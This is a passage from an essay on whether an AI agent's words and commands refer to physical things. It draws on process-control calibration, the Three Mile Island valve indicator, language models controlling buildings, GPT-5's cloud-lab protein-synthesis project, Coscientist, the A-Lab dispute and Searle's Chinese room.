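Human customers rely on workers in the same way. A client who tells a mechanic to "fix the noise" may have no idea what causes it. The mechanic finds a loose fan blade and tightens it, but the client's words defined the job as stopping that noise, and the client can say whether it has stopped. It would be odd to claim that only the mechanic had referred to the noise. An agent that forwards a tenant's complaint is one step further away, because it has never heard the noise. If the mechanic says the noise has gone and the tenant disagrees, the agent has to ask for a recording or send a third person to listen.

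A general at headquarters gives orders about a bridge known only from maps and reports. The soldiers decide how to hold it, and if the map is out of date, a lieutenant reports that there is no bridge. The report can show that the order was based on a mistake because the order was about a bridge. Most generals, however, have spent years in the field and know how much mud can delay troops. The comparison supports the claim that orders can be about things the person giving them has never seen, but it doesn't show that someone without field experience would give sensible orders. The café's agent, for example, ordered eggs and received them, but it should not have ordered them.

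Chris Downey, an architect in California, lost his sight in 2008 and kept working, reading plans printed in raised lines with his fingertips. Other people can check by eye how the light falls in a room he has designed, but his drawings still refer to its windows. So a person can give instructions about a building without being able to see. But an agent that works only through messages has no senses at all, whereas Downey can still walk through a building, touch its walls and hear how it echoes, and he remembers what buildings look like.

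The client, the general and the architect are all people whose words meant something before they hired or commanded anybody, so a critic can fairly object that these comparisons don't prove that an AI agent's words refer to anything. The comparisons do show that delegating observation and physical work doesn't stop a person's words from referring to things. If the agent's words are mere prompts, the reason must be something about the agent itself, not that somebody else does the work.

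An agent that hires someone to replace a filter can correct a failed attempt, as effective reference requires. If it receives a photograph of the old filter still in place, it can write again, ask what went wrong, and hire someone else if the answer is unsatisfactory. An alarm clock can't make such corrections, because it rings the same way whether or not anybody gets up.

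## Control software and the physical meaning of a command

A heater controller that receives the number 80 can't ask what it refers to, as a worker could if an agent's message mentioned "the back room". The number must already be connected to a particular vessel at a particular temperature. In a factory, engineers and technicians make that connection when they name the signals, choose the units, install the instruments and check them against more accurate ones.

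### From a number to a vessel and back

Suppose an agent at a soap factory has to bring a closed vessel of glycerol to 80 °C. It sends the number 80 to TIC-101.SP, which is a tag, the factory software's name for one signal. By a common convention, TIC stands for "temperature indicating controller", 101 is the number of the control loop and SP means setpoint. The engineers who built the plant wrote a tag list that links this tag to a memory location in one controller and gives its unit as degrees Celsius.

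The controller is a small industrial computer. Several times a second, it subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint and uses the difference to calculate how far to open a valve that lets steam into a jacket around the vessel. The valve is the actuator, the device that turns a signal into a physical change. As the glycerol approaches 80 °C, the controller closes the valve until the steam replaces only the heat that the vessel loses.

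The measurement comes from a thin platinum element in the glycerol. Platinum's electrical resistance rises with temperature in a well-known way, in the most common type from 100 ohms at 0 °C to about 130.9 ohms at 80 °C. A transmitter measures the resistance and sends a current of between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA) down a cable. If the transmitter's range is 0 to 150 °C, a temperature *T* produces a current of

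*I* = 4 + 16 × *T* / 150,

so 80 °C gives 12.53 mA. At the other end, the software reverses the formula and gets 80 again, which goes to the controller and the display. The scale starts at 4 mA so that nobody mistakes a broken wire, which carries no current, for a vessel at 0 °C.

Every link between the number and the glycerol can go wrong.

| Link | In the example | What happens if it is wrong |
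|---|---|---|
| Tag | TIC-101 belongs to the glycerol vessel | A different vessel heats up |
| Unit | Degrees Celsius | In Fahrenheit, 80 would mean about 27 °C |
| Scaling | 4–20 mA stands for 0–150 °C | The display and the vessel disagree |
| Controller | Opens the valve when the reading is too low | With the direction reversed, a vessel that is too hot gets hotter |
| Actuator | A steam valve on the vessel's jacket | If the valve sticks, the temperature doesn't follow the command |
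| Sensor | A platinum element in the glycerol | The reading drifts, or describes something else |
| Display | Shows the reading under the vessel's name | People and agents act on the wrong vessel |

### How a thermometer gets its authority

The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, defines calibration as two steps carried out under specified conditions (International Organization of Legal Metrology [OIML], 2012). Somebody first establishes how an instrument's indications relate to the values of a measurement standard. They then use that relation to get a result from an indication.

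A technician might put the glycerol vessel's platinum element in a bath beside a reference thermometer and hold the bath at 0, 75 and 150 °C in turn. If the transmitter sends 4.00, 12.02 and 20.00 mA, readings near 75 °C are about 0.2 °C too high, because the middle current should be 12.00 mA. The technician can record a correction. Altering the transmitter to remove the error is a separate operation, which metrologists call adjustment.

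The reference thermometer also needs calibrating. A measurement result has metrological traceability if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. A calibration laboratory may have checked the factory's reference thermometer against its own, which a national institute had checked. The institute uses temperatures fixed by the physical properties of substances, such as 0.01 °C, at which ice, water and water vapour can exist together, and about 156.6 °C, at which indium freezes.

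Suppose the standard uncertainties are 0.001 °C at the institute, 0.01 °C at the laboratory, 0.05 °C for the factory's reference thermometer and 0.3 °C for the transmitter. If they are independent, the total is

√(0.001² + 0.01² + 0.05² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.304 °C.

Nearly all of it comes from the last link, so a better transmitter would make a practical difference to the glycerol, while a better national standard would not.

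This chain resembles Kripke's chain of speakers, but an intention to follow earlier usage is not enough to maintain it. At each link, somebody has to bring two instruments to the same temperature, record how they compare, and repeat the comparison from time to time because instruments drift. Kripke's warning about circles also applies, because if the factory checked two thermometers only against each other, they could drift together and still agree.

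Scientists once faced that problem with thermometers in general. They wanted to know whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, but could not test this without a thermometer they already trusted, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, which gave him a reason to prefer air. The enquiry had started with people's sense of hot and cold, but that sense was no longer the final test of temperature.

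The factory's technicians therefore borrow too, relying on certificates and other people's work as the agent does. Nobody there learned what 80 °C is by touching something at that temperature, and few have seen the institute's standards. Their one advantage over the agent is that they can carry a second thermometer to the vessel.

Some properties that an agent needs to check, such as the species of a log, classify a thing without measuring it. JCGM (2023), the committee responsible for the vocabulary, includes a chapter on such properties in its draft of the next edition. The specialist who identified the beech was therefore doing work that metrologists now want to bring into the same framework as quantities.

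### A transmitter with the wrong range

One night the transmitter on the glycerol vessel fails, and a technician replaces it with one ranged from 0 to 200 °C. The new transmitter is accurate and has a valid certificate. But nobody changes the software, which still treats 4 to 20 mA as 0 to 150 °C.

Just after the swap, the glycerol is still at 80 °C. The new transmitter sends 4 + 16 × 80/200 = 10.4 mA, which the software converts to 60 °C. The controller opens the steam valve, and the vessel warms until the current is back at 12.53 mA and the display shows 80. The glycerol is then at

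200 × (12.533 − 4) / 16 ≈ 106.7 °C.

At every setting, the vessel's temperature in degrees Celsius is now four thirds of the number on the display.

The agent's "80" still refers to 80 °C, because the tag list specifies Celsius. If the number referred to 106.7 °C, the temperature it reliably produces, the display would be correct and the technician would have nothing to fix. The number doesn't refer to 12.53 mA either, even though the loop has held that current steady all along, because the agent was trying to warm the glycerol, not to set a current.

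Long use could change what a setpoint means, as it changed what "Madagascar" refers to. If operators had entered 60 for years whenever they wanted 80 °C, a new agent that took its setpoint from a recipe might be the one misusing the field.

The agent has lost effective reference to the glycerol's temperature, even though it still influences the vessel and receives measurements. If it learns about the swap, it can recover the true temperature by multiplying each reading by four thirds. Repairing the scaling is much better, because everything else in the software that uses the reading, such as a high-temperature alarm, is wrong by the same factor.

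Before it can do either, the agent has to discover the fault, and some obvious tests would miss it. If the agent raises the setpoint to 90, the display shows 90 while the glycerol reaches 120 °C. Cooling the vessel with ice can distinguish a live sensor from a display that only repeats the command, but here the reading dips as it should. A second screen connected to the same cable also shows 80.

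A better clue is in the log, where the reading fell by 20 degrees at the moment of the swap. A large vessel of glycerol can't cool that fast. The next cold start provides another clue, because the display shows 15 in a room at 20 °C. So does the steam meter, since heating the glycerol from 20 to 106.7 °C takes roughly 44 per cent more heat than heating it to 80. If the vessel had held water and been open to the air, the display would have stuck at about 75, because the water would have been boiling. Many newer transmitters can also report their range digitally.

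The agent can get all this evidence without a body, but it needs to know how quickly liquids cool and have a reason to check the log when the display shows the temperature it requested. If it has doubts, it can request a reading from a separate thermometer with its own transmitter, or ask a technician to take one with a hand-held thermometer.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

In the glycerol case, the display misrepresents a quantity that the sensor does measure. An indicator can also be accurate but show something other than what people think it shows. The best-known example comes from Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

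Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. The report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) explains that a light on the control panel indicated only that the power used to open the valve had gone off. The operators assumed that the valve had shut. Cooling water drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and much of the reactor's core was later uncovered and badly damaged.

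The same valve had stuck open a year earlier, and the plant had installed the light in response. But the light monitored only the command sent to the valve. Like the echo in the earlier calculation, it would have looked the same whether or not the valve had moved.

The four men who handled the first stages of the accident were all trained and licensed, though the Commission judged their training greatly deficient. They also had other evidence that the valve was open. The drain pipe below it reached 141 °C, and one emergency procedure gave 93 °C as a sign of an open valve. But the pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the reading to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. An alarm also indicated that water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building.

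The operators paid more attention to a rising water level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the system under pressure. They had learned to treat this as a sign of too much water, so they cut the emergency flow from about 3,800 litres a minute to less than 380. But the level was rising because steam bubbles were forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, which made this harder to work out.

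That afternoon the people in the control room heard hydrogen explode in the reactor building. They thought the thud was a ventilation damper slamming, and that the jump in pressure on a chart might be an instrument fault. They misidentified an event they had perceived directly because they weren't expecting hydrogen, and nobody recognised it as an explosion until late the next day.

A sensor on the valve itself would have been enough to alert the operators, and US regulators afterwards required plants to measure such a valve's position or the flow in the pipe behind it. Somebody beside the drain pipe might also have noticed escaping steam, so a critic could argue that the operators' bodies were in the wrong place, but a plant cannot station a person beside every pipe in a reactor building.

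Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's supplier, may have helped to end the leak by telephone. Soon after 6 a.m., he asked in a conference call whether anyone had closed the backup valve. The operators closed it at 6:22, but the Commission could not establish whether his question was the reason. Rogers had no more contact with the valve than a software agent would have had, but he knew the equipment well. The accident gives no reason to think that an agent would have done better than the operators. A language model with the same readings might also have attributed the pipe's high temperature to leftover heat.

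### Language models in control loops

Researchers have begun to connect language models to heaters, office buildings and production lines. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a model acted as the controller for a heating and cooling system. At each step, the model received the objective, some examples and the current sensor readings as text, and answered with an action such as a new thermostat setting. In other designs, the model works above the ordinary controllers, reading events from a production line as text and issuing commands or schedules. The agent at the soap factory is closer to these designs, because it chooses the setpoint and leaves the valve to the controller.

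The best evidence from a building in use comes from Office-in-the-Loop, a programme that ran for about seven and a half weeks in an office. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of work on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, reports that control by a language model reduced energy use by 47.9 per cent. According to *ThermoLLM* (2026), dissatisfaction with comfort also fell by 26.3 per cent against the baseline. Both results would be hard to get if the model's commands had little effect on the building. Neither figure measures how closely any particular room followed its setpoint.

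*ThermoLLM* describes such control as already highly feasible, while the review is more cautious. Of the 15 papers it found on control and optimisation, only the two about this office were close to practical use. It rates language models as more credible when they only explain control decisions or propose actions for a simulation, an optimisation program or a person to check. The review's caution seems right to the extent that one office can't represent hospitals, factories or even other offices. But that concerns the amount of evidence, and the evidence from this office is favourable.

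The office trial also tested adding thermal images of the building. They did not significantly improve the balance between energy use and comfort, and *ThermoLLM* suggests that they were redundant. For this task, at least, ordinary readings seem to have given the model most of the information it could use.

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) set a task closer to the glycerol example. Several language-model agents had to hold the average temperature of two heaters at a setpoint while a fan blew on one of them throughout. One agent assessed whether a control action brought the average closer to the setpoint. The experiments used both real heaters and a digital twin, a simulation of the hardware. If the setpoint is 40 °C and the heaters are at 50 and 30 °C, the agents have succeeded although neither heater is at 40 °C. They can therefore have effective reference to the average without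 having it to the temperature of either heater.

Researchers gave language-model agents 50 tasks in ordinary language on a modular production system, whose machines can be combined in different ways. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of the resulting sequences ran on the system and achieved their objectives. If each task had one sequence, 44 succeeded and 6 failed, and with so few trials the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 to 94 per cent. The figure comes from an earlier paper, so current models may do better, but a factory would not accept a controller that failed six tasks in fifty.

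A later experiment in the same project scored whether the agents' commands were correct and their reasons plausible. The 88 per cent is better evidence of effective reference than those scores, because a correct command sent to the glycerol vessel after the transmitter swap would still have overheated it.

### What official guidance recommends

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA et al., 2025) says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

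The document divides a plant into levels, with sensors and actuators at the bottom, then local controllers, then supervisory systems and displays, and business networks at the top. It places language models mostly at the top, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer that the plant send data out without giving the AI system lasting access to the plant's systems. An agent in that position would have a return channel but no control. It could notice the sudden drop in the glycerol reading, but would have to ask a person to act on it.

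When an AI system controls equipment, CISA and its partners recommend limiting what it does without a human in the loop, because of safety and delay. They warn that problems can grow before operators notice them. They also want plants to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and to test AI systems away from live production first. Such tests can miss later changes. In the transmitter example, a test completed before the swap would have found nothing wrong. The agencies therefore also ask operators to keep checking a system's performance after they install it.

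In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five other agencies released general guidance on adopting AI agents. It warns about agents that gain more access than they should and about unclear accountability. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's announcement of the guidance describes agents as able to act without human intervention, which the 2025 advice recommends limiting in industrial control. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft that the US standards institute released in September, counts building automation as operational technology. By that definition, the language model in the office trial was already controlling operational technology.

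The advice from CISA and its partners that is most relevant to grounding is their suggestion that staff learn to validate an AI system's output with alternative sensors, including human senses and measurements of vibration, temperature and voltage. A person may notice something that no instrument covers, like the damp patch behind the air unit. Touch would not help much with the glycerol, though, because a vessel at 80 °C and one at 107 °C both burn the hand. The technician would need a thermometer, preferably a recently calibrated one.

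## Automated laboratories

The agent at the soap factory sent a single setpoint, but an agent that orders biological experiments may have to specify hundreds of small quantities at once, and a mistake in any of them changes what ends up in a test tube. Cloud laboratories accept such orders by letting customers run automated instruments remotely through software, so an agent can use one much like any other program.

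In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published the results of a six-month project in which the language model GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues tried to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up bacteria, called lysate, instead of living cells. The mixture also needs DNA that encodes the protein, and many salts, sugars and chemical building blocks whose effects on one another are hard to predict. The researchers used a protein that glows green as a test case, because a light detector can measure how much of it each mixture has made. All of them worked for Ginkgo or OpenAI, which paid for the project.

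### From a design to a well and back

GPT-5 began each round by designing a batch of plates, which are flat plastic trays with 384 tiny wells. A design normally contained 78 recipes with four copies of each, and the remaining wells held controls and samples of the purified protein. Software checked each design against a schema, a formal description of what the laboratory could accept. Other programs turned the valid designs into instructions for the instruments. Robots then dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. The software sent the results back to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next batch.

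The schema had three levels.

| Level | What it describes | A mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | The layout of the wells, including controls and reserved columns | A recipe in a column reserved for purified protein |
| Sample | One recipe and its copies | Three copies instead of four |
| ReagentList | The ingredients of a recipe and their volumes | An ingredient that isn't in stock, or a volume that isn't allowed |

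Each rule records something that people at Ginkgo knew about their equipment and supplies. GPT-5 didn't have to know how a dispenser releases a droplet, because the schema would reject a volume outside the permitted range. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the check was meant to prevent "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but can't be carried out by robots. Rejecting a design takes a little computing time, while running a bad one wastes materials and most of a day.

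Because some designs failed the check, the researchers had GPT-5 generate twice as many as they needed and selected from the valid ones. In the first three of the six steps, another language model scored the designs in the role of a senior scientist. The researchers could not establish that designs with higher scores were better, since some of the best recipes came from plates with low scores.

### How a glow becomes grams per litre

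The light detector reports fluorescence in arbitrary units, so Ginkgo had to calibrate it against known amounts of protein. Suppose wells with 0.2 and 0.4 grams of purified protein per litre give readings of 10,000 and 20,000. A straight line through these two points shows that a recipe with a reading of 15,000 has made 0.3 g/L. Ginkgo's plates carried 15 known concentrations, each in three wells, and software discarded outliers and fitted a curve to the remaining readings.

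The concentration of the purified protein came from a different measurement, the amount of ultraviolet light it absorbed. If the absorbance is *A* and the light travels a distance *l* through the liquid, the concentration is

*c* = *A* / (ε × *l*),

where ε is a constant for the particular protein, which the researchers calculated. So when GPT-5 received a yield of 0.3 g/L, the number depended on a curve, a set of reference wells, a batch of protein that Ginkgo's staff had purified, and a calculated constant.

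An error in this chain would affect only some conclusions. If the purified protein had been half as concentrated as its label stated, every measured yield would have been twice the true yield, and every calculated cost per gram half the true cost. The ranking of the recipes would have stayed the same, so GPT-5 could still have found the best ones. But any comparison with another laboratory's costs would have been wrong, and no one could have detected the error from the yields alone.

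In Steps 0 to 2, GPT-5 received only the calculated yields. From Step 3, it also received the raw fluorescence, the yields of the controls, a measure of how well each curve fitted, any dispensing errors, and the time each plate had spent in the incubator. Incubation was meant to last 20 hours but sometimes lasted 30 when the laboratory was busy. Without the incubation times, GPT-5 could not tell a better recipe from one that had incubated for longer.

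### A cheaper protein

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes. A team led by the biochemical engineer Michael Jewett set the previous record of $698 per gram, with a mixture that cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 g per litre. The best new recipe cost $422 per gram, 40 per cent less. It made 3.04 g per litre, so a litre must have cost about $1,283.

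The six design steps used 480 plates. According to OpenAI, the laboratory tested over 36,000 recipes on 580 plates in the whole project. But the headline cost comes from tests in small tubes, where recipes made far more protein than on the plates GPT-5 designed.

| Recipe | Cost per gram in 2-mL tubes | Yield in 2-mL tubes (g/L) | Yield in 96-well plates (g/L) | Yield in 384-well plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
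| Jewett's team | $698 | 2.39 | – | about 0.25 |
| Cheapest new recipe | $422 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Most consistent new recipe | $430 | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |

The likely reason is oxygen, which reaches the liquid more easily in a tube. The cheapest recipe would cost about $4,400 per gram at its yield on a 384-well plate. Jewett's team also used tubes for its record, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, the $698 comes from that team's published figures, not from a run of its recipe with Ginkgo's lysate and DNA.

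In Step 3, people retested the most promising recipes by hand in tubes, while the cloud laboratory retested them in 96-well plates and returned those results to GPT-5. The 384-well plates therefore only approximated the conditions behind the final figure. Of the six best recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the one with the highest yield on 384-well plates came fifth in tubes. Six recipes selected as the best can't establish how well 384-well plate and tube yields usually agree, but they suggest that GPT-5 had much less influence over the yield in a tube than over what went into a well.

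GPT-5 had most of what effective reference to the contents of the wells requires. If it asked for more ribose, the robots dispensed more. The feedback it received was poor at first, because it couldn't tell from a yield whether a well had received the right mixture, but improved once the data included dispensing errors.

Most of the saving per litre had little to do with GPT-5's choice of ingredients. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90 per cent of the older recipe's cost, and the new recipes use 25 per cent lysate instead of 30, and roughly 40 per cent less DNA. The researchers give these as their standard amounts, so the model apparently didn't choose them. Everything else in a litre of the older mixture cost only about $144, so even free substitutes for all of it would explain less than half of the $393 saving. The model's more important contribution was to find mixtures that made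 more protein from less lysate and DNA.

### Two flawed plates

After the robots had run the 480 plates, the researchers found serious design flaws in two of them.

In one case, each well was supposed to contain 20 microlitres (µL) of liquid, including a fixed 2 µL of a standard buffer, but GPT-5's design changed the amount of buffer to make room for other ingredients. The total in the design stayed within 20 µL, but the total in the wells did not, presumably because a machine adds the same amount of buffer to every well regardless of the design. The researchers added a check to the schema to prevent the same error.

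On the other plate, the fault was in code GPT-5 had written. It converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so 2,000 nanolitres would become 0.002 µL rather than 2 µL. The wells ended up with only glucose and ribose and made no protein.

The first mistake broke an equipment rule that the schema had failed to enforce. The second is harder to guard against because glucose and ribose were both available ingredients, so the order for the plate was valid even though the experiment was useless. A schema can check a volume against a limit, but it can't detect that the agent meant a volume a thousand times larger.

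The researchers could have required every recipe to contain all four of the nucleotides from which the mixture makes RNA. That rule would have prevented the plate of sugars, but it would also have rejected the $422 recipe, which replaces one of the four with guanine and ribose. A rule about biochemistry may exclude the discovery that the researchers are looking for, unlike a rule about volumes, which only excludes experiments that the robots can't do properly.

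Other errors don't appear in the design file. If an ingredient settles out of its solution, the well's contents will be wrong even though the file is correct.

Smith and colleagues found hallucinations in two of 480 plates, about 0.4 per cent, and conclude that they were rare. That rate excludes invalid designs that the schema had already removed and any flaws that nobody discovered. A plate with no protein on it is easy to spot, but a unit error that left every well with slightly too little magnesium would only have made the recipes look a little worse than they were.

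### What people did and what GPT-5 did

In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) asked Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty how the work was divided. People chose the scientific problem, the measure of success and the limits on the designs. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols that controlled the instruments. The researchers kept this job from GPT-5 so that it would explore recipes instead of debugging robots. Staff prepared the lysate, the DNA and the stock solutions, and loaded and unloaded the machines. Of the paper's 52 authors, 46 worked at Ginkgo.

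An early problem with the data shows how the two sides depended on each other. GPT-5 wrote notebook entries on each round, and in the first ones it criticised the scatter between copies of the same recipe, where the standard deviation was sometimes more than 40 per cent of the mean. If four copies average 0.2 g/L, 40 per cent is 0.08 g/L, which is enough to hide a real difference between two recipes.

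GPT-5 could detect the scatter from the data, but the causes were in the stock solutions and the dispenser. Ginkgo's staff tested the solutions by hand, diluted some so the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and reformulated others to stop solids from forming. The median scatter fell to 17 per cent. GPT-5 didn't need to handle the liquids itself because the staff could, but they did need to take its report of the problem seriously.

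GPT-5 also proposed ingredients that the laboratory didn't have. The researchers asked it to rank its suggestions and bought the ones that were on sale, several of which ended up in the best recipes. Its most impressive proposal was to replace some expensive nucleotides with cheaper forms. The same substitution was central to the recipe from Jewett's team, but GPT-5 suggested it before anyone had given it that team's paper. Buntz counts this among the strongest evidence that the model did more than search through combinations. It may have picked up the idea from older papers in its training data, but human chemists also get many ideas from papers.

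Some of GPT-5's conclusions were less secure. In Step 5, recipes with the additive spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 g/L, against 0.131 g/L for those without it. GPT-5 suggested that spermidine stabilises parts of the protein-making machinery, but the recipes with spermidine may also have differed in other ways. The cloud laboratory could test whether spermidine itself raised the yield by varying only the spermidine on a single plate, which would be an intervention in Woodward's sense. The researchers describe GPT-5's explanation as plausible and in need of further experiments.

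#### Why Step 3 improved the results

The largest jump in performance came in Step 3, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer, the more detailed data and the paper from Jewett's team. In the same step, Ginkgo switched to a different DNA design and improved its lysate. Any of these changes could have raised the yield.

The researchers had one run with neither the new information nor the new materials and one with both, so they could not separate the two effects. They would also have needed a run with each change alone. According to Buntz, Jewett told *Nature* that the resulting recipe was "broadly similar" to his own and that it was difficult to know how much his team's work had helped.

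The improvement from Step 3 to Step 4 is easier to interpret, because the researchers kept a similar approach and the results improved again, as one would expect if GPT-5 was learning from its earlier plates. Luck may also have helped, since the best of several thousand noisy measurements tends to look better than it is. Scale could also explain the overall result, since the project tested more than 29,000 recipes in its six steps, while Jewett's team had tested 1,231.

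The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest* reports that Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, spent months planning a contest between a top scientist and OpenAI's latest models. Such a contest could show more clearly how much the model adds if both sides had the same materials and the same number of plates.

The results may also depend on the protein. The researchers tried one of their recipes on 12 other proteins, and only six had yields high enough to detect with a standard laboratory test.

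### Coscientist and a bubble of air

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier agent, Coscientist, built from GPT-4 and tools for searching the web, reading documentation and running code. Unlike GPT-5 at Ginkgo, Coscientist wrote its own instructions for the laboratory instruments.

In one test, Coscientist had to plan two well-known chemical reactions and write a program for a robot that handles liquids. It used the wrong name for a command to control the robot's heater and shaker. After the error, it looked up the command in the documentation, corrected the program and ran it successfully. Chemical analysis later found the expected products of both reactions. People had to move the plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

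In another test, Coscientist wrote valid code for a cloud laboratory to analyse a sample of caffeine. The laboratory ran the code and injected a bubble of air along with the sample. Boiko and colleagues noticed the bubble in the results and called for automated quality control.

The wrong name is easier for an agent to detect than the air bubble. Software can reject a command with the wrong name, and the error points to the mistake. An air bubble doesn't violate any rule of the programming language, so to recognise one, the agent needs to know what a good measurement of caffeine looks like or have a sensor that checks for air.

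### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab in Berkeley makes inorganic powders. Its robots mix the ingredients, heat them and measure the product by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software uses the pattern to identify what the powder contains. If the target compound makes up half of the powder or less, the system tries another recipe. The system doesn't rely on a general-purpose language model, though some of its programs were trained on the scientific literature to propose recipes.

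In 2023 the A-Lab's makers reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that automated analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable, and that the A-Lab had misidentified known compounds as new.

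Much of the dispute is about whether the atoms in the products are ordered. Suppose the predicted crystal has two metals that alternate regularly. A powder in which the same metals occupy the same positions at random may be a compound that chemists already know. If the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, X-rays may not distinguish the two arrangements. Leeman and colleagues thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of this kind. They also criticised looking only for evidence that the target is present, without testing whether known materials explain the X-ray pattern equally well.

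The A-Lab's makers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, published *Author Correction* in January 2026 to explain that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive.

The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) therefore reports 36 successes from 57 targets, counting a partially disordered version of a target as a success. The critics were largely right about novelty. The narrower claim that the robots often made the intended materials has held up better, although it depends on that generous definition of the target.

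Nobody disputes that the A-Lab produced powders or that its detectors recorded X-rays. The trouble arose when software identified compounds from the X-ray patterns. Ginkgo's plates carried samples of the protein that GPT-5 was trying to produce, so the software could compare measurements of the same protein. The A-Lab had no samples of its targets, and simulated their X-ray patterns from predicted structures instead. An agent that searches for new materials will often lack a reference sample, because nobody has made the material before. It then needs a second kind of measurement, such as a chemical analysis, and needs to try to disprove its own identification.

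### Agents that write protocols and run instruments

Newer systems give language models more of the work that Ginkgo reserved for its staff. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that writes laboratory protocols from requests in ordinary language, with software that checks them and helps it correct errors. In tests in three simulated laboratories, its first attempt succeeded 97 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the agent can write protocols that suit a laboratory's software, but little evidence of how those protocols would fare with physical problems such as spills and air bubbles.

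An AI model that knows a subject may still be bad at using its instruments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a 2025 study of agents that operated an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine probe. Models that answered questions about the field well were not reliably good at the laboratory work, and they sometimes departed from their instructions. Current models are more capable, but the study is a reason to test them on the instrument itself.

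In August 2026 Anthropic announced the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. It gives each device a driver with simple commands to read or set a value. People can add notes in ordinary language about details missing from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm, and the driver combines them into a reference file that also lists the device's safety limits. A schema like Ginkgo's describes one kind of experiment, while these drivers are meant to let an agent use machines it has never encountered. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a driver can't work out accurate limits for itself. If someone enters the wrong weight, the agent will use it to plan its movements.

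Early trials suggest that agents can learn a good deal about a device by operating it. In one trial, Anthropic's model Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to check how the beam had moved, and adjusted it again. It then wrote a program that could align the laser without the model's help. At QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its required frequency 99.3 per cent of the time without human help.

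Claude did worse with a practical problem at the biotechnology company Genentech, where protein samples had foamed and caused errors. The researchers had to guide Claude to see that the fault was in the liquid, not the software. Someone could add a warning about foam to a driver's notes, but only after learning that the samples foam.

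## Whether the agent's own internal states acquire the content

After the Genentech researchers guided it, Claude could use the word "foam" in a report just as they could. The researchers' thoughts were about the foam, but it is less clear whether any of the model's internal states were also about it, or whether the model only passed on a word that the researchers and their instruments connected to the samples.

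An agent could have effective reference whether or not its internal states acquire the content, since control, feedback and correction don't depend on what those states are about. But if all the content stays with the intermediary, the agent, like a telephone, transmits messages about things without having internal states that are about them.

### Searle's room with a laboratory attached

Searle argued that a camera and motors would only bring more symbols into the Chinese room, and the argument works just as well for an interface. Suppose some of the strings Searle passes out of the room are commands to a rented laboratory, and some of the strings coming in are temperature readings from a probe in a beaker. He doesn't know which ones, and he sorts them all by the same rules.

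The systems reply is that the person in the room is only part of a system that includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that he memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese.

This answer works less well once the room has a laboratory, because Searle can memorise a rule book but not a heater, so part of the system stays outside him. But this doesn't help the systems reply much. If the laboratory employs a technician who reads Chinese, the system contains someone who understands "60 °C", but that doesn't make the system as a whole understand it, because the program contributes nothing to the technician's understanding.

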